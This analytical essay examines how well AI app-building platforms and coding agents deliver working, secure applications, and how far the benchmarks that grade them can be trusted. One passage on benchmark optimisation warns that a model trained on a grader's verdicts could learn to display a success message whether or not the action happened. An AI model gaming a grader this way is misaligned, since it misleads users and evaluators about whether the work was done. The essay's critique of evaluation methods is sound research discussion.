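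AfterQuery's *App-Bench* tests whether the applications work. It gave five platforms and five coding assistants, all in their December 2025 versions, six applications to build, including a hospital dashboard, a pharmacy system and a rental booking site. Each brief lists 20 to 40 required features and does not allow the tool to ask questions. Two experienced developers independently checked every feature by hand, and they counted visual flaws only if the flaws stopped something from working.

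| Platform | Comparisons won on looks, August 2025 | Required features that worked, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Orchids | 67.5% | 76.8% |
| Lovable | 54.8% | 25.8% |
| Bolt | 48.9% | 53.6% |
| v0 | 41.2% | 64.9% |
| Replit | 38.9% | 35.1% |

Orchids ranked first of the five platforms on both looks and function. Lovable ranked second on looks but last on function, while v0 ranked fourth on looks and second on function. The rank correlation between looks and function is 0.3, or -0.4 without Orchids, so five platforms are too few to show whether the two usually go together. Still, a buyer who chose Lovable over v0 for its designs would have received fewer than half as many working features.

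Some of the difference may come from the four months between the tests, or from the tasks, since a landing page is very different from a hospital dashboard. The platforms have changed a lot since then, and the best models have improved sharply on Vals AI's benchmark since March, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to which platform is best today.

Several of the tools in UI-Bench probably used the same underlying models. Jung and colleagues attribute the differences in the designs they produced to how each tool handles the brief, what templates it has and how it organizes its agents. This is further evidence that a model's score, on patches or other tasks, doesn't determine what a platform's customer gets.

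### The best of three attempts

App-Bench counts only a tool's best attempt at each application. In an example from AfterQuery, a tool scores 25 out of 40 points on its first attempt, 0 on its second because the application fails to deploy, and 30 on its third. Its final score is 75%, but the average of its three attempts is 46%. The clinic's owner could also build the application three times, but would then have to work out which version was best. AfterQuery used two developers to do this.

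The benchmark is also stricter than real use because nobody reports faults to the tool or asks it to fix them. Corrections raised completion rates considerably in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, so an owner who keeps reporting faults might get more working features than these scores suggest.

The tools handled some kinds of application much better than others. On average, the ten tools delivered 65.4% of the features of a financial dashboard but only 27.6% of the features of a hospital dashboard, which needs several user roles and live updates of bed availability. Some versions of the hospital dashboard gave every user the same role. Others had separate pages for each role but never saved the roles in the database, so everyone who signed in became a guest. One switched between two home pages every half second, no matter who signed in. The clinic's application is simpler than a hospital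 dashboard, but it also needs three working user roles.

The five platforms averaged 51%, while the five coding assistants averaged 37%, or 46% if one that scored zero is excluded. AfterQuery attributes the platforms' lead to their ready-made templates and components. The platforms handled sign-in and basic database work reliably, and fewer of their applications failed to deploy. But when a feature had no ready-made component, they often supplied a superficial placeholder or failed altogether. This suggests that the clinic's sign-in would probably have worked in 2025, but an unusual rule about deposits would have been less certain to work.

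### What can an owner tell by trying it?

Most owners will judge an application by using it. Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, studied how well people without special training do this. They gave 96 briefs to Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio, which produced 288 applications. Participants tried two applications made from the same brief, rated each one separately, then compared them side by side. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 1,071 comparisons from 205 people.

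When people rated each application separately, the three platforms scored almost the same, at about 3.9 out of 5 for clarity. Firebase Studio scored slightly lower than the others for ease of use. But when people compared the applications directly, they chose Firebase Studio's most often on every question, including ease of use. An owner who has built only one application has nothing to compare it with, and may decide it is good because nothing looks wrong.

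Participants also said which application they trusted more. Firebase Studio came first, Bolt second and Replit third, the same order as for visual appeal, though with only three platforms the match could be a coincidence. Trying an application in this way doesn't reveal its access rules, so a high trust score is not evidence that the application keeps records private.

About a quarter of the applications never appeared on the participants' screens. The researchers had moved them all to one hosting service, run by the company that employs most of them. An application made for Replit's hosting may fail elsewhere, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to move an application than of how often one fails on its own platform.

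None of these three studies measured how an application performs with many users at once. An application can apply a rule correctly for two simultaneous patients and still stop loading pages when 200 arrive. Of the owner's five questions, this one has the least evidence.

### Audits of applications already online

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined applications that people had published. They searched GitHub for projects in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code, and found 9,041. The typical project took 8.4 days from its first change to its last. Only 1,007 of the projects, or 11%, had a working public address. People may have abandoned the others, kept them private or never meant to publish them.

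The researchers picked 200 of the live web applications at random. Four AI audits of each application produced a total of 11,150 reports of possible flaws, many of them duplicates. The researchers removed the duplicates and had an agent test whether an attacker could exploit each flaw. Two researchers had to agree on every flaw that remained, which left 1,186 confirmed flaws. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one, and about two-thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. Faulty access control, the kind that would let Tom read Priya's notes, affected 64% of the applications. One of these was a health care provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

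Bigger applications had more flaws, averaging 2.1 for those with up to 5,000 lines of code and 12.4 for those with more than 20,000. Stronger security instructions and a hardened harness led to fewer flaws but did not eliminate them.

Deng and colleagues did not audit human programmers' applications in the same way, so we can't conclude from the 91% that a cheap freelancer would have done better. Open-source projects may also include more experiments than paying customers' applications do. The clinic's owner still needs to know whether strangers can read the notes, however well a freelancer would have done.

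*Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review of the research, cites a much lower figure from the security firm RedAccess. The firm found about 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other files made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and about 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. The two results are compatible because Deng and colleagues counted any exploitable flaw, while RedAccess counted only publicly visible company data, which most applications do not hold. The 5,000 cases also show that organizations use these products for real work, sometimes before the applications are ready.

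### How much work is left?

An application can pass every test and still be expensive to maintain. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (da Mota, 2026) tests Lovable, v0 and Replit for maintainability. Between 6 and 21 May 2026, da Mota gave each platform the same brief for a wildlife park's website three times. SonarQube, a program that searches code for known bad practices, then estimated how long a programmer would need to fix those it found.

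| Platform | Lines of code per application | Estimated repair time per application | Duplicated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 5,694 | 21 hours | 0% |
| v0 | 9,194 | 5 hours | 7% or less |
| Replit | 16,137 | 9 hours | About 60% |

The repair times are much less reliable than they look. Lovable's three applications needed about 4, 30 and 30 hours, so the average of 21 is not typical of any of them. More than half of Lovable's total came from a single complaint, that the code used outdated functions. The paper also cites an earlier study in which developers fixed only 13% of the problems that SonarQube reported, so programmers evidently consider most of them unimportant. The estimates cover only the tidiness of the code, and nobody checked whether the nine applications worked. All nine were built with the platforms' free versions.

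The duplication in Replit's code could matter more to an owner, because an agent that changes one copy of the refund rule may miss the others. But some duplication is harmless, and the study didn't test what happened when somebody asked for a change.

*EvoWeb*, which did test changes, suggests that their reliability is a bigger concern than their price. Even the best models satisfied only about the first 7.3 of ten successive requests before a result fell short, averaged over users with different levels of tolerance. Crashes and similar errors also became more frequent as the requests accumulated. The ten requests cost $14.40 in model fees with Claude Fable 5 and $3.18 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although platforms set their own prices.

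Results also depended on the language of the requests, which matters to business owners who don't write in English. GLM 5.2's main score was 0.552 in English, 0.445 in German and 0.602 in Hebrew, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well in all six languages tested.

The platform may also limit the people who do the remaining work. In *Shift-Up* (2026), a developer interviewed a real client and then described the application to Lovable, which produced and hosted a good interface after a couple of prompts. But the platform restricted the technical choices, and hosting the application elsewhere would have meant switching to other tools. The team left the application as a prototype. This was a single project, and an owner with no developer might welcome fewer choices.

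An owner most needs to know how many hours of work a new application takes before it is ready for use. To measure this, somebody would take new applications from each platform, work on them until they passed an agreed set of checks, and record the hours. Some of that time would go on tasks that no agent can do alone, such as opening the payment account or deciding who covers for Priya. SonarQube's estimates include none of these tasks.

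### Do vibe-coded products last?

Constantin (2026) reports in *“We’re way past vibes,” says Lovable’s Anton Osika* that Osika, Lovable's chief executive, argues that people should build the solutions to their own problems and that AI-built applications are well past the vibe-coding stage. The best evidence for the second claim would be products that have earned money for years, but the technology is too young to have produced many.

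In *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product*, Brodzinski (2026) followed up on three startups featured in success stories about Lovable. The stories cited annual recurring revenue, which for a young company is often its latest monthly income multiplied by twelve.

| Startup | Early claim | What Brodzinski found by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plinq | $450,000 a year, after three months | A later report of about $100,000 in total over six months |
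| Lumoo | €700,000 a year, after nine months | No news of its target of €1 million by the end of 2025 |
| Quicktables | €90,000 a year, after two months | Sold with little publicity |

Plinq's early figure works out to $37,500 a month, and its later one to less than $17,000. Plinq and Lumoo have both raised money, but Osika was a prominent investor in each.

This evidence is too weak to support Brodzinski's conclusion that nobody can yet vibe-code a successful product. A company may stay silent about a target for many reasons, and a quiet sale can still be a good one. If Plinq had been growing, its six-month average would also be lower than its best month. But Lovable has every reason to publicize its customers' greatest successes, so the difficulty of confirming these three is a reason to doubt them.

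Typical earnings seem to be small. *바이브 코딩 1인 창업, 돈 번 사람은 정말 있나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether solo founders make money from vibe coding, cites an analysis of 986 one-person startups with revenue confirmed by their payment accounts. Among the 528 that were earning anything, median revenue was $445 a month. The sample covers solo startups in general, so some may not have used vibe coding. By contrast, Stan reports that eight in ten Lovable users plan to make money from what they build.

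The clearest success Lee cites is Base44, a vibe-coding platform that the website company Wix bought for $80 million in cash six months after it was founded. The sale shows that people will pay for vibe-coding tools, but not that the applications built with them last. Lee argues that vibe coding has made products cheaper to build but no easier to sell. If so, low revenue may have little to do with the quality of the software.

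Some products failed because of their software. In March 2025, a founder without technical training announced that Enrichlead, a paid service, contained no handwritten code. *Vibe Coding* recounts that within 48 hours intruders broke into it using secret keys left in the front end and bypassed its paywall, and the founder soon shut it down. The founder built Enrichlead with Cursor rather than a platform that supplies its own back end, and today's agents are much better. Enrichlead is a well-known example of what can go wrong, but one example can't show how often this happens.

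The clinic doesn't plan to sell its booking system, so revenue is also the wrong test for it. The application would be a success if it took bookings for five years and the receptionist spent less time on the phone. Few people would announce that, or that they had gone back to a paper diary after a month, so there is least public evidence about internal tools, which are among the things Lovable's customers most often make. A platform could fill this gap by following a random sample of published applications for two years and reporting how many were still in use, how often they failed and how many hours people spent repairing them.

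An application on a hosted platform also depends on the platform staying in business. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (2026) reported that Mocha, Anything and Rocket were closing, and that customers had to move their applications to avoid disruption. Anything had come fourth of ten in UI-Bench sixteen months earlier. If the clinic's platform closed, the owner would have to move the database and the patients' accounts as well as the code, redirect the payment company's messages to a new address and restart the reminders, all without losing the appointments that patients booked during the move.

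## Can tests of whole applications be trusted?

Much of the evidence that AI-built applications oversell stock or mix up users' roles comes from tests of whole applications, so these tests need the same scrutiny that OpenAI and METR gave SWE-bench. Whole applications are harder to grade than patches because the grader must test each program without knowing its pages and buttons in advance.

### How a browser agent gets a grade wrong

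Most of these benchmarks use a browser agent as the grader. Suppose one step in a test plan for the physiotherapy clinic is to cancel Tuesday's appointment. The agent takes a screenshot, reads a list of the page's buttons and text boxes, and chooses one. It clicks, looks at the page again, and repeats until it can mark the step as passed or failed.

The agent may overlook a cancel button inside a menu and fail an application that works. It may also run out of actions before it reaches a verdict. Tran and colleagues report that Vibe Code Bench gives the grader at most 100 actions per plan and counts a plan that ends without a verdict as failed. The agent may also pass an application that doesn't work, for example when the page shows "Appointment cancelled" but the server never changed the booking. A person following the same plan would probably make the same mistake, unless the plan included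 checking the therapist's calendar.

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur by comparing an agent's grades with human grades on 100 web pages. The agent agreed with people 80% of the time when it could take 5 actions and 86.7% when it could take 15. With the higher limit, timeouts fell from 6.7% of cases to none, but failures to find the right element rose from 3.3% to 9%, probably because the agent got far enough to look for it. The grader was an older open-weight model, so current models may do better.

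Errors also occur in both directions. In *TeleGen* (2026), a study of website generation, a person regraded 60 of a browser agent's verdicts without knowing what they were. The person agreed with 28 of 30 passes and 26 of 30 failures. Those rates imply about 33 wrong passes and 21 wrong failures among the study's 647 verdicts. These errors nearly cancel out, so correcting them would lower the overall pass rate only from 76% to 74%. A comparison between models can therefore be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, but this doesn't help an owner who wants to know whether one application works. Because the sample is small, the true number of wrong passes could be anywhere from about 9 to 105.

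Some benchmarks avoid grading errors by testing only what the grader can handle. *EvoWeb* excluded dragging, sliders, hovering and keyboard navigation after a review of about 200 grading runs, along with any test that needed a user role the grader couldn't reach. Its applications have no sign-in. These limits make the grades more reliable, but they also prevent the benchmark from testing, for example, whether one therapist can read another's notes.

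### Why one study found 32% agreement and another 99%

Tran and colleagues checked the graders for Vibe Code Bench on 18 applications with 1,401 test steps. Two of three human reviewers graded each application by hand, and four AI models graded the same steps. The table shows how often two graders gave a step the same verdict.

| Pair of graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 88.6% to 93.6% |
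| A human and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7% to 87.5% |
| Two of those three models | 86.4% to 87.8% |
| A human and GPT-5.2 | 31.8% to 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 and another model | 33.1% to 38.8% |

Agreement in browser grading ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%, and every figure below 83% involves GPT-5.2. Tossing a coin for each step would match a reviewer about half the time, so with agreement as low as 31.8%, GPT-5.2 must have had a systematic fault as a grader. It was still one of the best builders on the same benchmark. Grading with it cost 9 cents per plan, against $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6, so a team that chose its grader by price would have published nearly worthless scores. Vals AI chose Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with the reviewers 86.4% of the time on average.

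*ViBench* reports 99% agreement between its grader and human experts over 1,082 steps, or about 11 disagreements. A better grader may explain part of the difference from 86.4%. Vals AI's agent points and clicks, while Replit's writes small programs to control the browser and adapts them to what it finds in the application. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's account, also reports that this grader can handle files, simulate a lost connection and test applications that several customers share.

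A grader's agreement with humans also depends on how the humans made their judgments. Vals AI's three reviewers worked separately and never settled their differences. They agreed with each other at most 93.6% of the time, so no grader could have fully matched all three. Some of the mismatches were human mistakes. Krishnan noticed that the agent was often more persistent than people and found working features they had marked as missing. Experts who settle their disagreements first, or who review a recording of what the grader did, have fewer reasons to differ from it. High agreement is also easier to reach when most steps obviously pass. If 95% of steps work, a grader that passes everything will be right 95% of the time.

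Even 99% may not be enough for an all-or-nothing score. Suppose an application is flawless, but the grader wrongly fails each step with a small, independent probability. The application passes only if the grader makes no such mistake:

| Chance of wrongly failing a step | Flawless applications that pass, 11 steps | Flawless applications that pass, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
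| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 57% | Under 1% |

With a 1% error rate per step, the grader would reject 63% of perfect applications whose tests have 100 steps. ViBench's real errors must be less damaging, because Georgian reports that the best model on the ViBench leaderboard had passed 87.8% of the tasks by May 2026. Either the tasks have far fewer than 100 steps, or few of the grader's errors mark a working step as failed.

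Vals AI originally passed an application on a test plan if it completed 90% of the steps, a threshold that Krishnan says it based on how often human testers agreed. In a typical plan, this allowed for one grading error, but it also allowed one real fault. For example, an application could book an appointment and write a note in the first ten steps, fail the eleventh by letting Tom open Priya's note, and still pass. Under the stricter rules in place since November, the second model reviews failures and can correct the grade of a working application that was wrongly failed. It doesn't review passes, so an application that displays a false success message can still pass.

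### What the benchmark decides before the agent starts

Application benchmarks also make some decisions for the model, though fewer than SWE-bench does. Vals AI tells every model to build the pages with React, store the data in Supabase and package the result with Docker Compose, a tool that starts all the parts of an application together. Tran and colleagues found that without these requirements, the applications varied too much to grade at scale. The payment and email services run in test mode, so the tests would not detect a wrong live payment key.

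The benchmark also settles most requirements in advance. Krishnan wanted descriptions so unambiguous that independent developers could each pass every test. This is fair to the models, but it gives no credit to an agent that would have asked the clinic's owner about late cancellations. The agent still has to design the database and access rules, so the benchmark covers more of the design than a patch test, but it does little to test whether an agent can discover requirements or choose an architecture.

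It also tests models more than platforms, because every model works in Vals AI's harness instead of Lovable's or Replit's. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a harness can change the result by having five models build the front ends of 70 applications in two open-source harnesses. GLM-5.3 came last of the five in OpenHands, with 40% of its applications accepted, and second in OpenCode, with 49%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did 12 points better in OpenHands than in OpenCode. A platform that picked its model from a ranking made in another harness could therefore pick the wrong one.

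*ViBench* lets its agents choose the technology but gives them a product requirements document. *EvoWeb* phrases its requests as a customer would, but all its applications run in the browser, with invented data and no outside services. None of these benchmarks tests a whole job like the clinic's, from an incomplete brief to an application that takes real bookings.

### Scoring without a correct answer

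To write a test plan, somebody has to decide what the right application does. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoderBench*, tried to grade applications built from open-ended requests without test plans or a reference solution. They collected 1,572 requests people had sent to an online AI service. Three language models drafted a checklist for each request, and human experts merged and corrected the drafts. For a work timer, the checklist covers setting, starting, pausing and resetting it, and playing a sound at the end. An AI judge then scores the application against the checklist.

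This works for almost any request, but the judge decides whether the features are present by reading the code without running it. It might find a function that cancels appointments but miss that the cancel button never calls it. Reading the code can also reveal problems that clicking through the application can't, such as a missing check on the server, if that check is on the list. The requests are also tidier than those users send to a real platform. Liu and colleagues merged each conversation into a single request, and only 78 of the 1,572 requests are vague.

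The checklist results are three of 24 measurements. The others include code quality, appearance and loading speed. To combine them, the researchers asked staff at the company that supplied the requests to rank what mattered most. They received 899 responses but kept only the 141 that took more than two minutes. Measurements earned points for their position in each ranking, and the total points determined their weights. The 141 people included 22 in legal roles but only two designers. A clinic's staff might well have ranked the measurements differently.

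The weights given to different scores can decide which application ranks higher. Suppose application A scores 60 for function and 95 for appearance, and B scores 85 and 60. With equal weights, A wins by 77.5 to 72.5. If function counts for 70%, B wins by 77.5 to 70.5. Security isn't among the nine areas WebCoderBench measures, so no choice of weights would reveal that strangers can read the therapists' notes.

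Qiao and colleagues handle this better by marking some criteria as mandatory before any model starts. An application succeeds only if it runs and every core task meets all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. In OpenHands, the five models averaged 87.7% on individual tasks, but only 51.5% of their applications succeeded. On a separate public set of problems, nearly a third of the failed attempts had a task score of 90% or more, so the task scores alone would have made these applications look almost finished.

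### Small samples of products that keep changing

Building each application only once is a poor guide to what the next customer will get. Qiao and colleagues had each model build every application three times. On average, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 48.6% of the applications. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same success rate, but Kimi K3's results were mixed on 66% of the applications and Sol's on 37%. An owner whose first attempt failed would therefore have more reason to try again if they were using Kimi K3 than if they were using Sol.

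Grading errors may account for some of this variation, but probably not most of it. Tran and colleagues had three models build six applications five times, and separately had the grader check the same finished applications five times. Depending on the model, between 74% and 93% of the variation came from the builds rather than the grading. Repeating the builds is therefore more useful than regrading one of them.

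But repeating the tests is expensive. In November 2025, Krishnan put the cost of grading at $10 to $20 per application, often more than the cost of building it. Grading three attempts at 50 applications would therefore cost $1,500 to $3,000 per model. A patch test only has to run some code, which is one reason laboratories can afford to use hundreds of tasks.

Results for a platform also go out of date quickly. According to ZenML, Replit runs live experiments on most changes to its agent's instructions, tools and models, often several at once. Two customers who submit the same brief on the same day may therefore get different versions of the agent, and a single benchmark test of Replit covers only one version.

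### Who makes the tests, and who can check them?

Many of the organizations behind these benchmarks gain from the results. Replit, which sells a vibe-coding platform, helped build ViBench. Georgian, its research partner, invested in Replit soon after their collaboration began to take shape in July 2025 and led a $400 million funding round in March 2026. Georgian writes that the research contributed to that deal. At least one SWE-WebDevBench researcher works on a platform that competes with the six tested. AfterQuery, Mercor, Scale AI and Snorkel AI sell data or evaluations to AI developers, who have more reason to buy when models do badly. Vals AI is an evaluation company.

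These interests don't make the findings false, and patch benchmarks have them too, since Scale AI made SWE-bench Pro and Cognition sells a coding agent. A finding is more credible when organizations with different interests reach it independently. For example, the JoyFrontBench researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com found much the same gap between parts and wholes as Replit did with ViBench 2.0. ViBench's 99% agreement figure has less support because it comes only from the people who built the grader.

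Developers can also improve a score without improving their product as much. Georgian reports that Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to decide whether a new version is good enough to release, and hopes that model developers will optimize for it too. This is a sensible use of a benchmark, but every decision based on it favors versions that suit its tasks, even if nobody cheats. When Tsai and colleagues trained small models with a browser agent's grades as the only reward, the models tended to produce bare pages that worked. When they rewarded appearance alone, the pages looked better but didn't necessarily work. If a grader accepts a confirmation message as proof that an action succeeded, training on its grades could teach a model to display the message whether or not it did.

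Keeping tasks private limits this, while publishing them lets outsiders find faults. The benchmarks make different choices:

| Benchmark | Tasks held back | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench | 50 of 100 applications | The harness, recordings of the agents' work, the finished applications and sample tests |
| ViBench | None, as it is open source | The benchmark, its grader and a public leaderboard |
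| ViBench 2.0 | 9 of 17 products | The other 8 products |
| EvoWeb | None | All requests and tests, and the code for running and grading them |
| JoyFrontBench | 70 of 100 problems | The other 30 problems |

It is unclear how much of Vibe Code Bench is held back, because Tran and colleagues call the other 50 applications public in their conference abstract and private in another version of the paper. The published recordings help outsiders check the results, but if they cover the held-back half, future models could learn its tasks from them.

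*EvoWeb* also regraded every run with three models from other companies, a check that others could copy. Each new grader reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of models, and the reversed pairs were already close. No grader favored its own developer's models.

Independent replication is the rarest safeguard. Saxena and colleagues released the SWE-WebDevBench code so others could repeat their study. *Partial Routing* reused ViBench, but its researchers have ties to Georgian, so it isn't an independent check. SWE-bench has had far more scrutiny than the newer benchmarks, which may have equally serious faults that nobody has looked for. Benchmark builders could let an outside auditor read the private tasks, and publish each set of tasks once they replace it.

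### What a sound evaluation would combine

No single kind of test can judge a platform, but several together could cover most of the clinic's needs. An evaluator would give the brief to the platforms themselves, have each one build the application several times, and apply these tests:

| Test | Example of a fault it could catch at the clinic |
|---|---|
| A simulated owner who answers questions | The agent never asks about late cancellations |
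| Browser plans that check results from a second account | The page shows "Confirmed" but saves no appointment |
| Direct requests to the server from several accounts, some at the same moment | Tom can read Priya's notes, or two patients get the same slot |
| Publishing, with a payment account in test mode | The server never receives the message that a patient has paid |
| Patch tests on a finished application | Adding a second site breaks existing bookings |

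Patch tests do the last job better than a browser agent. They are cheap to run and exact, they give the same result every time, and they can show which rule a change has broken. They are usually hard to write for a new application because nobody knows what names its code will use, but this problem disappears if every platform starts from the same existing application. *VibeSWEBench* already grades back-end work with human-validated tests and no AI judge.

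Each test needs its own minimum score, and the grader needs testing too. People could recheck a random sample of its passes and failures. Programmers could also plant known faults in a working application, such as a false confirmation or a missing access rule, and count how many the grader finds. Checking its accuracy on ordinary steps isn't enough, because it may be right about 99% of them and still miss every privacy fault.

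Combining test methods is practical. According to Anthropic, Bolt's team took three months to build a system that uses automatic code checks, browser agents and AI judges. But all of these tests depend on somebody guessing what customers will ask for and how they will react.

Replit also collects evidence from real use through A/B tests, in which some customers get a new version of the agent and others keep the old one. The company compares whether people in each group continue their projects, what they spend, how satisfied they seem, and whether they publish anything. ZenML reports that some changes looked good in offline tests but made things worse for customers, though it doesn't say how many. Another Replit system groups records of failed sessions by what went wrong. In one case, it revealed that setup was quietly failing in a growing number of projects. An agent proposed a fix and a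 new test, ran ViBench to check that nothing else had got worse, and engineers released the fix the same day.

Such data can be hard to interpret. If the agent starts working longer on each request, it may be doing more for the customer or making no progress. Outside evaluators can't check the data unless the platform shares it. Customers can also react only to what they notice. If a new version built applications faster but left out the rule protecting the therapists' notes, more owners might publish, their satisfaction might rise, and the A/B test would favor the new version even though it exposes the notes.
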